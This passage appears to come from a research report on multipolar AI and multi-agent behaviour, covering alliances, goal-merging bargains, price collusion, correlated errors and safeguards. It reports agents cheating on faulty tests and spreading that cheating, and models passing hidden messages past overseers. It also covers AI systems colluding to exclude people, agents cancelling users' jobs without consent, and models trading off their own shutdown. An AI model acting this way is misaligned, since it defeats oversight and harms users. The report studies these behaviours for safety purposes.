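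A balance like this lasts only if growth is slow enough for alliances to form. If all three systems grow at the same rate, their shares never change. But suppose the leader's power doubles every six months and its rivals' power every twelve. The leader then matches both rivals combined after

12 × log₂(60/40) ≈ 7 months

If the leader doubles every month and its rivals double every two months, the rivals have about five weeks to notice the danger, agree on terms and act. During that time, the leader may be keeping its best models private.

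The allies also have to stay loyal. Each would prefer the other to bear the burden of resisting the leader, and the leader can offer either of them a separate deal. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on games that include the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting but both do badly if both defect. Over ten rounds, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time until the ninth round and never in the tenth, when the other player could no longer punish it for defecting. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 56.9% of the time in the last round. An ally can also behave differently after its developer replaces the model. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50.3% with GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% with GPT-5 Nano.

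One unreliable partner can end cooperation. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026), large models always cooperated with one another in the prisoner's dilemma, but every pair that included a small model with 8 billion parameters ended up in mutual defection. The small model defected, and its partner defected in response.

Established groups may be harder to break up. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026) describes about 4,400 small societies of agents with arbitrary group labels. When agents had to give up points to be generous, the label alone had little effect, and they favoured their group mainly because they had seen its members favour each other. Agents would not leave an established group for payment, though some weaker models accepted a free invitation to switch. This suggests that an alliance with a record of mutual help could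 survive bribery, although the stakes in these games were only points.

### Bargaining over a merged goal

In a standing balance of power, every system has to use resources to guard against the others. The Lag-Attack-Defence model left out bargaining, but systems that could bargain well would have strong reasons to do it. *freeing thucydides*, a forum essay, argues that rational agents would prefer a suitably weighted lottery to a destructive fight even if their goals were mutually exclusive. If A would win a war 60% of the time, both sides do better by drawing lots that give A a 60% chance, because this preserves what the war would have destroyed. This doesn't hold for an agent that values its opponent's losses for their own sake.

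Parties that want different things can do better than a lottery. Suppose A and B dispute two resources, X and Y. A values X at 10 and Y at 2, and B values X at 2 and Y at 10. They could agree to act as one system that maximises

U = wU_A + (1 − w)U_B

where U_A and U_B are their utilities (numerical measures of how much each values an outcome) and w is A's weight, between 0 and 1. Giving X to A adds 10w to the total, and giving it to B adds 2(1 − w), so A gets X if w is above 1/6. By the same reasoning, B gets Y if w is below 5/6. For any weight in between, each party receives 10. In an even fight for everything, each would expect at most 6.

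The weights depend on what each party could get without a deal. If A would win nine fights in ten and fighting damaged nothing, A would expect 10.8 from fighting and refuse to settle for 10. A deal that gave A all of X and 40% of Y would match that 10.8 and leave B with 6, compared with the 1.2 B could expect from fighting. This deal corresponds to w = 5/6, where the merged system is indifferent about who gets Y.

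If both parties valued the resources identically, even a slightly larger weight for A would give it everything. They would need equal weights and a separate rule for dividing the resources. Utilities also have no natural common unit, so the parties have to agree on how to compare their scales before the weights mean anything.

### What would make a deal hold

An agreement between two AI systems to merge their goals is worth little to one if the other can take what the deal gives it and attack anyway. *Cooperation with and between AGI's* (McCluskey, 2022) describes the ideal solution from the systems' point of view. They would read each other's code, negotiate terms that give each as much control over the future as it could expect without a deal, and adopt a shared utility function. Since neither would still have its old goal, they would have no motive to cheat. Or they could jointly build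 a successor with the merged goal and hand over their resources in small steps, so that neither is ever very vulnerable to the other.

Each method requires trust in some form of inspection. As *freeing thucydides* points out, reading a model's weights doesn't reveal how it will behave, one party could sabotage a jointly trained successor, and every verification tool itself needs verifying. The essay's reply is that an agreement needs only enough verification, which a simple calculation illustrates. If cheating would gain a party g when it succeeds and cost it L when the other side catches it, a detection probability q deters cheating when

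qL > (1 − q)g

With g = 10 and L = 30, a detection probability q above 25% is enough to deter cheating. But if successful cheating would bring complete victory, g might be 1,000, and with the same L, q would have to exceed 97%. Deals over limited stakes should therefore hold much sooner than a full merger would.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of supporting cooperation among six language models in four kinds of social dilemma. Without support, the models consistently defected in one-round games. Binding contracts and mediators worked best. A mediator announces in advance how it will act for the players that delegate their decisions to it, depending on how many do. Such delegation is a small, temporary merger. Repeated play worked much less well when partners changed, which is a problem for shifting alliances. The experimenters guaranteed that the contracts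 and mediators would work as described, but real AI systems would have to build such guarantees themselves.

Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* treats failed bargaining between AI systems as an existential risk in a multipolar world. Two systems that faithfully serve their principals could still misjudge each other and start a war that neither wanted.

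### Agreements that leave people out

A singleton could form this way long after the first powerful AI systems arrive. According to a 2020 summary of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, a multipolar world might end through a treaty, or through a second technological transition large enough to give one system a decisive strategic advantage. In his earlier paper on singletons, Bostrom suggested that support for one could grow as global coordination problems became more obvious, and that a catastrophe could speed this up, just as the world wars led to the League of Nations and the United Nations.

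The terms of such a treaty would matter more to people than the number of systems that joined it. In a 2022 list of reasons to expect AGI to be lethal, Yudkowsky argued that superintelligences could coordinate by reasoning about each other's code, which people cannot reliably do. Twenty superintelligences with different goals would then probably cooperate with one another and exclude humanity. Trying to play them off against each other would fail for the same reason.

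Research on the causes of war gives this claim some support. Goldstein expects AI and people to have trouble bargaining because AI capabilities are hard to measure, AI systems are opaque, and AIs and people analyse information differently. Two AI systems of similar design would have less trouble with the last problem, and possibly with the other two, so they could reach agreements with each other that neither could reach with people.

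*Gaming the Future*, a book from the emerging-technology nonprofit Foresight Institute, is much more hopeful about cooperation. It proposes creating a variety of AI systems that restrain one another, like the branches of government under the US constitution. Property rights, contracts and secure digital commerce would let people and AIs cooperate voluntarily, and future agents would prefer to join these institutions rather than replace them. The book considers a takeover by a single power the worst case, even if its intentions are good, because positions of great power attract people who want power. It also expects a single shared utility function to repeat the failures of Soviet central planning.

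McCluskey expects the truth to lie somewhere between Foresight's view and Yudkowsky's, and cannot tell which is closer. His objection to Foresight's view is that the US constitution works only because politicians have a limited ability to collude, while AI systems will have better tools for cooperation than people do. His example is cats, which are good at getting people to feed them and pay for their medical care. But people also cooperate to have cats spayed, and cats cannot influence that decision.

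He also rejects the comparison with Soviet planning. Companies that give their employees shares come close to having a single goal, profit, and they often let those employees decide how to pursue it. A merged AI could likewise contain competing strategies and models of the world. It is also not always clear which interactions are voluntary. A large enough AI population would heat the Earth with its waste energy without the consent of the people living there.

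McCluskey questions Yudkowsky's view on timing and feasibility. He thinks AI systems at roughly human level are unlikely to merge their goals, which gives people some time. An AI's values may not fit into an explicit utility function, and others may be unsure what code it really runs. Humans also evolved under strong pressure to understand each other, and developers will probably put less emphasis on this skill in AI. People may have enough bargaining power to get some of their values into the shared goal. If they have no bargaining power, their interests will count only as far as the AI systems that have it care about them.

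One hopeful possibility is that many AIs each have roughly human values with different random mistakes, so that the mistakes cancel out when the AIs merge. Suppose n systems have equal weights, each system's error has standard deviation σ, and any two errors have correlation ρ. The error of the merged goal then has standard deviation

σ√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If 100 systems make independent errors, the merged error is a tenth of a single system's, but if their errors have a correlation of 0.5, it is still 71% of a single system's, and adding more systems barely reduces it. McCluskey considers it wildly optimistic to assume that mistakes will be mostly uncorrelated, and this would be even less likely for systems that share a base model or training data.

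McCluskey finds more promise in Drexler's specialised services, which could make collusion difficult. Drexler recommended having diverse systems propose answers and other systems criticise them. The systems would keep no memory between problems and see only the information their task requires. McCluskey gives these methods a 50% chance of providing enough time to find a more stable solution with superintelligent advice. But they require extra resources, and he doubts that ordinary developers will bother unless concern about collusion becomes widespread.

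### A coalition of defensive AIs

People could also form a coalition deliberately. Dan Hendrycks, the AI safety researcher who co-wrote the proposal for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, has suggested a coalition of defensive AIs that together hold uncontested power. It would restrain hostile systems, and could provide the central defence that a world full of unpatched machines might need, while dividing control so that no single member has to dominate.

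A coalition with a simple majority of power would not win reliably. Under the contest rule with m = 3, a coalition with 60% of all power defeats the rest only 77% of the time, while one with 90% wins about 99.9% of the time. If ten equal members hold that 90% and one of them joins the outsiders, the other nine still win about 99% of the time. If four members change sides together, the chance falls to 62%. The members can therefore check each other as long as they are unlikely to defect together, which is a reason to build them on different base models.

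Such a coalition would itself be a singleton, but it would be safer than a single dominant system if its members kept separate principals and goals. If they later merged their goals, that protection would disappear, and nobody outside the coalition would have the power to object.

### Whether models cooperate with their copies

Copies of one system might find it easiest to act as a single agent. If they share goals, a copy may even accept its own shutdown for the good of the group. In experiments, current models respond to information about who their partner is, but inconsistently.

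In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) had pairs of different models play 20 rounds of a game in which each received ten points per round and could put some into a shared pot. They falsely told some models that they were playing against themselves. When both players had instructions to favour collective welfare, being told this made GPT-4o contribute about 2.3 fewer points per round. When GPT-4o had selfish instructions and its partner had neutral ones, it contributed about 2.2 more. With reworded instructions and fewer reminders of the partner's name, most of the differences shrank to less than one point.

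Knowing a teammate's model family can also make agents cooperate less well. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports this effect in games where the whole team succeeded or failed together.

Reasoning alike may matter more than sharing a name. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told nine models how similar the other player was, from 0% to 100%, before a one-round prisoner's dilemma. Each player got 2 if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 3 and the other got 0. Suppose a player expects both to defect, which would give it 1, and considers cooperating instead. If the other player would make the same change with probability b, cooperating gives an average of 2b, which is more than 1 when b is above one half.

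| Model | Response as the stated similarity rose |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | Went from always defecting to always cooperating, which they reached at 60–80% similarity |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Cooperated most, 70% of the time, at 80% similarity, then fell back to never cooperating |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Always defected |
| GPT-4o | Mixed both choices throughout, cooperating slightly more as similarity rose |

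These results rest on ten samples per decision, but the pattern in the first row is very clear. The models mostly justified cooperation as the best way to serve their own interests, so it does not show loyalty to their own kind. Kundu and colleagues also cite Za, Panos and Cuheln (2026), who found that cooperation depended on whether agents expected to reason alike, not on whether they were the same model. Coalitions could therefore form across company lines. However, cooperation based on similarity became much harder with more than two players, even though the same kind of calculation gives a threshold of one half for the team's three-player game.

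The models were also easy to mislead about similarity. Gemini and Claude cooperated more as the stated similarity score rose, even when it came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls. On a difficult exam, pairs of models gave very different answers, and scores based on those answers led to an average payoff of 1.02, close to mutual defection. But when the models read each other's answers and explanations and judged the similarity themselves, they rated it highly, and the payoff was 1.62. An AI that relied on such judgements could join an alliance with a partner that did not reason like it.

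In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, Perrault and Wilder (2026) studied why agents cooperate. In their simulation, an agent earned credits for tasks, paid ten credits per round for its computing power, and faced shutdown if its balance fell below zero. It chose how to divide work and pay between itself and another agent, which the researchers described as its continuation, a "fork" of it, or a model with the same or different weights.

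OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol valued credits for its continuation, for a fork and for a model with similar goals as highly as credits for itself. It often accepted its own shutdown if its continuation would gain 10,000 credits, but almost never if a fork would. Both duplicated the agent's entire context, so their descriptions differed only in the word "continuation" or "fork". Sol was also often willing to have its continuation shut down in return for 100 credits for itself, as if only their combined total mattered. The Chinese model GLM 5.3 behaved broadly like Sol.

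Claude Fable 5.1 valued nearly every other agent's credits as highly as its own, whether or not the agent was a copy, and would let itself shut down to keep another agent running. The main exception was an agent that spent its spare credits on video games. Fable favoured its own copies only when the researchers said they would repeat the test many times and score each model by its average credits. Under the same instructions, Sol and GLM kept more credits for themselves, although cooperating with copies would have raised their scores.

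Perrault and Wilder caution that small changes in framing can greatly alter these choices, so the results may not predict behaviour in other settings. They expect developers to train more stable dispositions into future agents, because an agent that works for long periods among others with different goals needs a consistent way of dealing with them.

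## How groups of AI agents behave when they interact

Developers mostly test AI agents one at a time, but an agent that behaves well alone may behave differently among others. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, describe three ways in which groups of agents fail:

- **Miscoordination** occurs when agents share a goal but choose incompatible ways of reaching it. Hammond and colleagues trained one model to pull over to the right for emergency vehicles, as American drivers do, and another to pull over to the left, as Indian drivers do. Together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes. Models without this training failed in 2 of 40.
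- **Conflict** occurs when agents with different goals end up with a worse outcome than they could have reached together. In a test called GovSim, language models shared a resource such as a fishing lake. Even the most advanced models kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of runs.
- **Collusion** occurs when agents cooperate although people want them to compete. German petrol stations began adopting pricing algorithms widely in 2017. Where two stations competed, adoption raised their margins by 28%.

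Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to decline as AI gets better at communicating, but warn that more capable agents could make conflict and collusion worse. Whatever the agents' goals, a group can also fail because its members copy each other's mistakes or neglect a job that nobody assigned.

### How cheating spreads

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied agents that cheat to pass an automated check. The 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents, most running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code could not pass. The instructions forbade agents to tamper with the tests or write code that recognised them. An agent that could not finish was supposed to stop and explain why.

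In Vaid's experiments, 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record that showed everyone's code and whether each submission was accepted or rejected. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% cheated. Most of the increase seems to come from one sentence telling agents that the system would accept any code that passed the visible tests. When lone agents were given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, while 4 of 68 team agents cheated without it.

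Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. This comparison probably exaggerates the effect of seeing a cheat, because a problem that leads one agent to cheat is likely to lead its teammates to cheat too. In a later experiment, Vaid controlled how many accepted cheats the record contained. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the share of agents that cheated rose from 44% when the record held no accepted cheat to 96% when it held one. The share rose from 9% to 86% with GPT-4.1 and from 17% to 58% with GPT-5.6 Terra.

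Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. This does not show that Claude models generally resist cheating, since Vaid cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

An accepted cheat shows other agents how to cheat and that cheating is permitted. The permission matters, since copying fell from 96% to 68% when a line was added saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance. But for many agents, knowing the method is enough. When an AI reviewer checked the submissions, it rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated.

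Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which saw six neighbours' unlabelled code. One agent in each network was told to cheat in every round. On one programming problem, the share of other agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. On another problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

Cheating carried over from one problem to the next within a conversation. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat on their first problem, 70% also cheated on their second, even though the record was now empty, compared with 32% of agents that had not seen one. When a new agent took over with only notes from an agent that had seen a cheat, it cheated 39% of the time.

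Warnings helped most when they came early. When the cheat had no label, 20% of agents cheated after an honest agent sent a chat message naming the faulty test and the rule. When the system had already accepted the cheat, 82% cheated despite the same message. In the networks, the cheating rate was 12% with warnings and 30% without them.

All these tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The results are therefore better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it starts in ordinary use.

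### Who is responsible in a team

Agents in a team can also neglect safety without copying anyone. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single Claude agents with teams of a manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. In one task, they had to build a program that decided which patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less.

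It could not do both. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 people to catch 95% of the cases. The average cost would then be at least

0.27 × $4,000 + 0.73 × $500 = $1,445

The agents knew both targets and had to decide which one to miss. Teams gave up patient safety more often than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams' programs than for single agents' programs. The gap was 36 points with Claude Opus 4.7 and about 1 point with Claude Sonnet 4.6. On another task, a news recommender that was supposed to limit misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. A developer therefore can't predict how safely a team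 will act from how its model behaves alone, or from how a team behaves on a different task.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to someone else. Agents in teams kept to their assigned modules. They tested the complete program less often than single agents did, noticed harm less often, and were less likely to fix the harm they noticed. Across all the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on safety. The difference fell to 4 points after the researchers controlled for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it. This correlation supports their explanation but can't prove it, and the link was weaker in the recommender task.

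Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. Two other measures did more:

- The manager named one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any file. This raised the sepsis score by 26 points.
- The manager wrote a safety specification before dividing up the work. This raised the score by 15 points, apparently by making agents more cautious, since they did not test any more than before.

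Using both raised the score by 32 points and was the most reliable arrangement across tasks. The study tested only Claude models and evaluated teams by how closely they matched a single Claude agent.

### When each person has a separate agent

A manager can appoint a safety lead because the whole team works for one principal, but agents that serve different people may have nobody in charge. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested this situation in 77 scenarios with up to five models. It compared a single coordinator that served every user with a team of agents, one per user, that could exchange messages. The table shows the results for Claude Opus 5.

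| Shared resource | Measure | Coordinator | Separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' computing budget | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the maximum | 64% | 30% |
| Queue for adding code before a release | Value of the code added, as a share of the best plan | 92% | 81% |
| Clinic calendar, with patient details spread over several calls | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 85% | 70% |

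In a fourth setting, agents arranged group meals and trips. The coordinator honoured one user's special request about twice as often as the separate agents did.

Larger groups often stalled. As teams sharing the computing budget grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 82% to 25% with GPT-5.6 Sol and from 66% to 10% with Claude Sonnet 5. GPT and Qwen agents also cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent, between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Claude Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with these changes usually achieved a higher total value than other runs of the same scenario, so a better result for the group could be unfair to the users whose jobs were cancelled or shrunk.

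Separate agents don't have to do worse than a coordinator. In the clinic, Paliskara and colleagues told agents to book urgent patients the same day, act on information from other callers and finish the booking before ending the call. The success rate with Claude Opus 5 rose from 70.5% to 95.3%. The coordinator's rate was 84.3%, but it did not have these instructions.

A coordinator also has to see everyone's requests, which rival companies or patients may not accept. The scores don't reflect this drawback. Similarly, in the privacy experiments with hospital and office data, one agent with all the data made better decisions but also passed on more facts that it should have kept private.

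### A town and a village

Most of these experiments end after one task, but *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026) simulated a tourist district of Pokhara, Nepal, for up to 26 weeks. Its 100 agents worked, shopped and ran businesses, and the software tracked every rupee.

Business revenue was 4.62 times as high in runs with many tourists as in runs with one-twelfth as many, because 1.50 times as many businesses made sales and each of those earned 3.07 times as much. Total wages were only 3% higher, a difference that could be chance, so they made up 20% of revenue instead of 90%. Owners changed about 0.3% of the 3,981 menu prices. In a real town, busy employers would probably compete for staff and raise their prices.

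Money given directly to agents also barely circulated. Regmi and colleagues gave 5,000 rupees to each of 20 randomly chosen agents. About 13 simulated days later, these agents still held 96.7% of the money. They spent 3% to 4% of the windfall, whereas human households typically spend 20% to 50%.

These results may reflect this particular simulation more than AI economies in general. Agents used the price-setting tool only about 18 times in 28,000 actions, and the design already made menu prices sticky. Regmi and colleagues did not test whether reminding owners that they could raise wages would change the outcome. Replacing the small Qwen model behind the agents with another changed every outcome they measured. Median wealth, for example, fell 23%. Removing the agents' memory had no detectable effect.

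The AI Village, a project of the nonprofit Sage, is a less controlled test of agents working together in the real world. It began in April 2025 with four agents that shared a group chat and each had a computer and internet access. They raised about $2,000 for charity. Later agents organised a small public event in San Francisco, but they also spent hours looking for a list of contacts that one of them had apparently invented. Such inventions are also common in more controlled tests. In Paliskara and colleagues' study of group meals and trips, 58% of Claude Opus 5 teams made at least one unsupported claim about a person, according to an AI judge. The Village has no comparison group, and people sometimes helped the agents, so it can show what kinds of failure occur but not how common they are.

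### Prices and bargaining

The agents in Pokhara rarely changed their prices. Agents that only set prices can learn to keep them high, even when nobody tells them to. Economists call this tacit collusion when the sellers have no agreement.

It works through the threat of a price war. Suppose a seller earns 10 a month while it and its rival both charge a high price. If it undercuts the rival, it earns 15 for one month and then 6 a month for good, because the rival cuts its price too. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be how much the seller values next month's profit compared with this month's. Keeping the price high pays if

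10/(1 − δ) ≥ 15 + 6δ/(1 − δ)

which means that δ must be at least 5/9. A patient seller keeps the price high, and an impatient one undercuts.

In 2020 Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed that Q-learning algorithms, which learn by trial and error, can arrive at high prices when they compete repeatedly. According to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), Sara Fish and colleagues extended this research to language models and found that the agents also colluded, even when the wording of their instructions was changed. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites a study in which language models running competing firms divided product markets among themselves without exchanging messages.

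*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether collusion survives when the sellers differ. The agents, based on the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1, could see their own sales and profits but did not know how demand depended on price.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
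| Five patient agents | 3% |
| One patient agent and one that seeks quick profit | 10% |
| Two agents with unequal access to market data | 7% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| A language model and a Q-learning algorithm that keeps learning | 8% |

Adding a third seller did not protect customers from high prices, but having five sellers nearly removed the problem. Prices also fell when the sellers differed in patience, data or type of algorithm. They did not fall when the sellers' models differed only in size, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed. Owners who buy different sizes of the same kind of model may therefore compete less than one would expect from the number of owners.

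The best evidence from real markets concerns algorithms simpler than language models. In Germany, margins at petrol stations rose only where all local competitors had adopted algorithmic pricing, which fits Keppo and colleagues' finding that mismatched sellers collude less. Companies started using language models to set prices too recently for a comparable study.

Agents have begun to buy and sell for people, but most published trials are still simulations. Anthropic's Project Vend, in which Claude set prices in a small real shop, is an exception. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), models ran a simulated business for a year and bargained with suppliers. Accepting a supplier's first offer captured 50% of the negotiable price range, while Kimi K2.6 captured 60% and Claude Opus 4.7 81%. The choice of model made about four times as much difference as the supplier's bargaining style. If real markets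 work the same way, people with weaker agents will pay more.

*When Agents Shop for You* (2026) reviews other simulations in which agents overspent or agreed to unreasonable deals. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) used AI agents to repeat an experiment first done with people, in which sellers know more than buyers about what the buyers need. About 50% to 60% of the human sellers took part. Often nearly all the agents took part, but trade was much more concentrated on a few sellers.

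### When many agents make the same mistake

Agents that share a base model also share its blind spots, so one misleading input can make them all fail at once. Adding more agents averages out only the errors they do not share. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and measured the part of their behaviour that did not respond to the gap between the price and the asset's true value. The variance of this part was 0.021 for a single model, and 0.010 would remain however many models were added, so adding models could reduce the variance by only about half.

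The more capable two models were, the more alike they behaved, and sharing a developer made no significant difference. The 21 pairs came from only seven models, so they provide weaker evidence than 21 independent pairs would.

Similar behaviour among agents is useful when it is correct. When Ross and colleagues replaced random traders with AI agents in a simulated market, prices followed the asset's true value more closely. They then used commentary to tell every agent that the value signal was 25% to 30% too high and that it should trade on the lower value. When all the traders were AI agents, pricing errors rose to five to seven times the baseline, and only 42% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's trades pushed the price in the right direction. Because the commentary told agents how to trade, the test was closer to a coordinated attack than to ordinary bad news.

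Using models from different companies does less to prevent shared errors than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. More accurate models agreed more in their errors, even when they had different developers and designs.

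Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 employers that each used a randomly chosen model to pick the top quarter of applicants for interview. If the employers' choices had been independent, 0.75^20, or 0.3%, of applicants would have received no interviews, but in the simulation about 20% received none. Some of this agreement is reasonable, since a weak applicant should do badly with every employer, but shared errors can also leave good applicants without interviews.

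In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) similarly found an average error correlation of 0.77 among GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlation among human forecasters is typically 0.1 to 0.3. By the formula for the error of a merged goal, averaging three forecasts reduces error variance by 15% when the correlation is 0.77 and by 53% when it is 0.2.

A majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions about Colombian law, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. At least one model had the correct answer on 98.4% of questions, but voting could not identify which one.

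Pairwise comparisons can also understate the risk that every system fails at once. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 5.2% of the problems, while the correlations between pairs of models predicted 2.3%. That 5.2% is only 17 problems, and an error in the answer key would look the same as a universal failure. The paper also compared 15 models on a mixed set of tests, where errors were only slightly more correlated within model families (0.53) than between them (0.46). Changing supplier therefore protects an organisation much better against an outage than against errors that models share.

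When many agents make the same choice, the result can be bad even if each choice is reasonable. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), agents given the same warning kept avoiding the quieter road, and the other road filled up. In mixed groups with many agents, the agents' journeys averaged 80 minutes, compared with 44 minutes for people.

*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes groups of nine agents that wasted capacity because they tended to make the same choice. A simple remedy is to give each agent something different to react to. Putting a different number in each agent's instructions raised the average number of completions from 6.00 to 7.25 with GPT-5.6 Sol and from 5.04 to 7.25 with Gemini. It made no difference with Claude Haiku and no significant difference with GPT-5.6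 Luna. Sol's groups did worse when all nine agents were given the same number than when they were given none.

### Sandbox economies and layered safeguards

Some researchers want to design the markets in which agents meet, instead of correcting each group of agents separately. Tomašev and colleagues call such a market a sandbox economy in their 2025 paper *Virtual Agent Economies*. Its most important feature is how easily money and goods cross its boundary. If agents trade in a currency that they can't freely exchange for dollars, a crash among agents does less damage outside the market. But agents in a completely sealed market couldn't buy groceries for people. Tomašev and colleagues expect the boundary to be very open unless people deliberately design it.

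One proposal is to hold auctions in which each user's agent starts with the same budget. This could help when, for example, researchers share a computing budget and nobody has decided whose job matters most. According to *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), existing protocols let an agent access a resource, pay for it, and prove its identity and past conduct, but they don't determine who gets the resource when many agents compete for it.

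*Distributional AGI Safety*, the paper that proposed the patchwork hypothesis, places the sandbox within four layers of protection. Market rules control how agents trade, and each agent must meet basic safety standards. Monitors watch the whole network for dangerous patterns, and regulation assigns liability and limits the concentration of power. If one layer misses a problem, another may catch it, provided the layers don't share a weakness. Monitors that run on the same base model as the agents would share many of the agents' weaknesses.

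Overseers who read agents' messages may still miss hidden communication. In a study that Hammond and colleagues describe, GPT-4 passed hidden messages to another model 26% of the time without an equally capable overseer noticing. Weaker models succeeded less often.

Identity systems would link each agent to a principal, so an agent with a bad record could not return under a new name. Reputation would then give agents a reason to behave well with strangers. But an agent's record is a poor guide to its behavior after its developer replaces the model, and many agents with perfect records may share an undiscovered flaw. A reputation score can also reward bad behavior. In Vaid's experiments, the "accepted" label, a simple form of reputation, encouraged agents to cheat.

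Speed limits give people time to intervene when agents react to one another. In 2011, two pricing programs on Amazon kept raising their prices in response to each other until both listed a biology textbook at about $24 million. The same kind of feedback can be costly in financial markets. During the "flash crash" of May 2010, US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes, and an automatic five-second pause in one important futures market helped stop the fall. Such pauses work against fast spirals but do little about sellers that keep prices high for months, and they could make matters worse in groups of agents that already stall.

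| Remedy | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Safety lead and written specification | Worked in most tests with teams of Claude agents |
| Early warnings from honest agents | Reduced cheating in programming tasks, mostly with one model |
| Mixing different types of pricing algorithm | Lowered prices in a simulated market |
| Different inputs for each agent | Helped two of four models |
| Accepting code only after hidden tests | Vaid recommends it but did not test it |
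| Trading pauses | Stock and futures exchanges use them, but none of these experiments tried them on language-model agents |
| Identity and reputation systems | Technical standards exist, but evidence that they make agents behave better is lacking |
| Sandbox economy with all four layers | A proposal without a full trial |

### One safeguard step by step

Paliskara and colleagues tested a simple safeguard for group orders. Suppose four people share a food order with a spending limit, and one of them wants only a side dish. That person's agent sends this request to the others, but another agent may place the order before reading it. In the original runs, the ordering agent had been sent the request at least 94% of the time, but had it in view when placing the order only 47% to 67% of the time, depending on the model.

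The safeguard sits in the ordering software, outside the agents:

1. The agents edit the shared order and send one another messages.
2. One agent tries to place the order.
3. The software checks whether that agent has unread messages.
4. If it does, the software blocks the order until the agent has read them.
5. The agent can then change the order and try again. The order goes through once no messages are waiting.

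The researchers reran group orders and bookings that had previously failed, both with and without the safeguard, because some succeed on a second attempt by chance. Claude Opus 5 agents honoured the request in 45.5% of reruns without the safeguard and 73.1% with it. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 30.3% and 62.3%. Allowing only one lead agent to place the order did no better than an ordinary rerun, which suggests that reading the messages mattered more than who was in charge.

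The safeguard makes an agent read a request, but the agent can still ignore it. A hostile agent might also block an order indefinitely by sending a stream of messages, so a public version would need a limit on messages or a deadline. The safeguard works only because every order has to pass through the same software. Agents that deal with one another across the open internet have no shared checkpoint, so somebody would have to build one and persuade the agents' owners to use it.

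## Competition and selection among AI systems over time

A safety lead or a rule about unread messages protects one task at a time, but over years more depends on which AI systems people keep copying and which they retire. A population that starts out mostly aligned could drift away from human interests without any attack or merger if systems that do less for people spread slightly faster than others. A singleton could limit how its members compete, so this drift is mainly a danger in a world where no one can limit competition.

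### Three conditions for selection

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that evolution could shape AI systems much as it shapes living things. The argument uses three conditions from the biologist Richard Lewontin, none of which mentions genes:

1. Variation means that individuals differ. AI agents differ in their goals and abilities, and owners add to the differences by adapting them to particular jobs.
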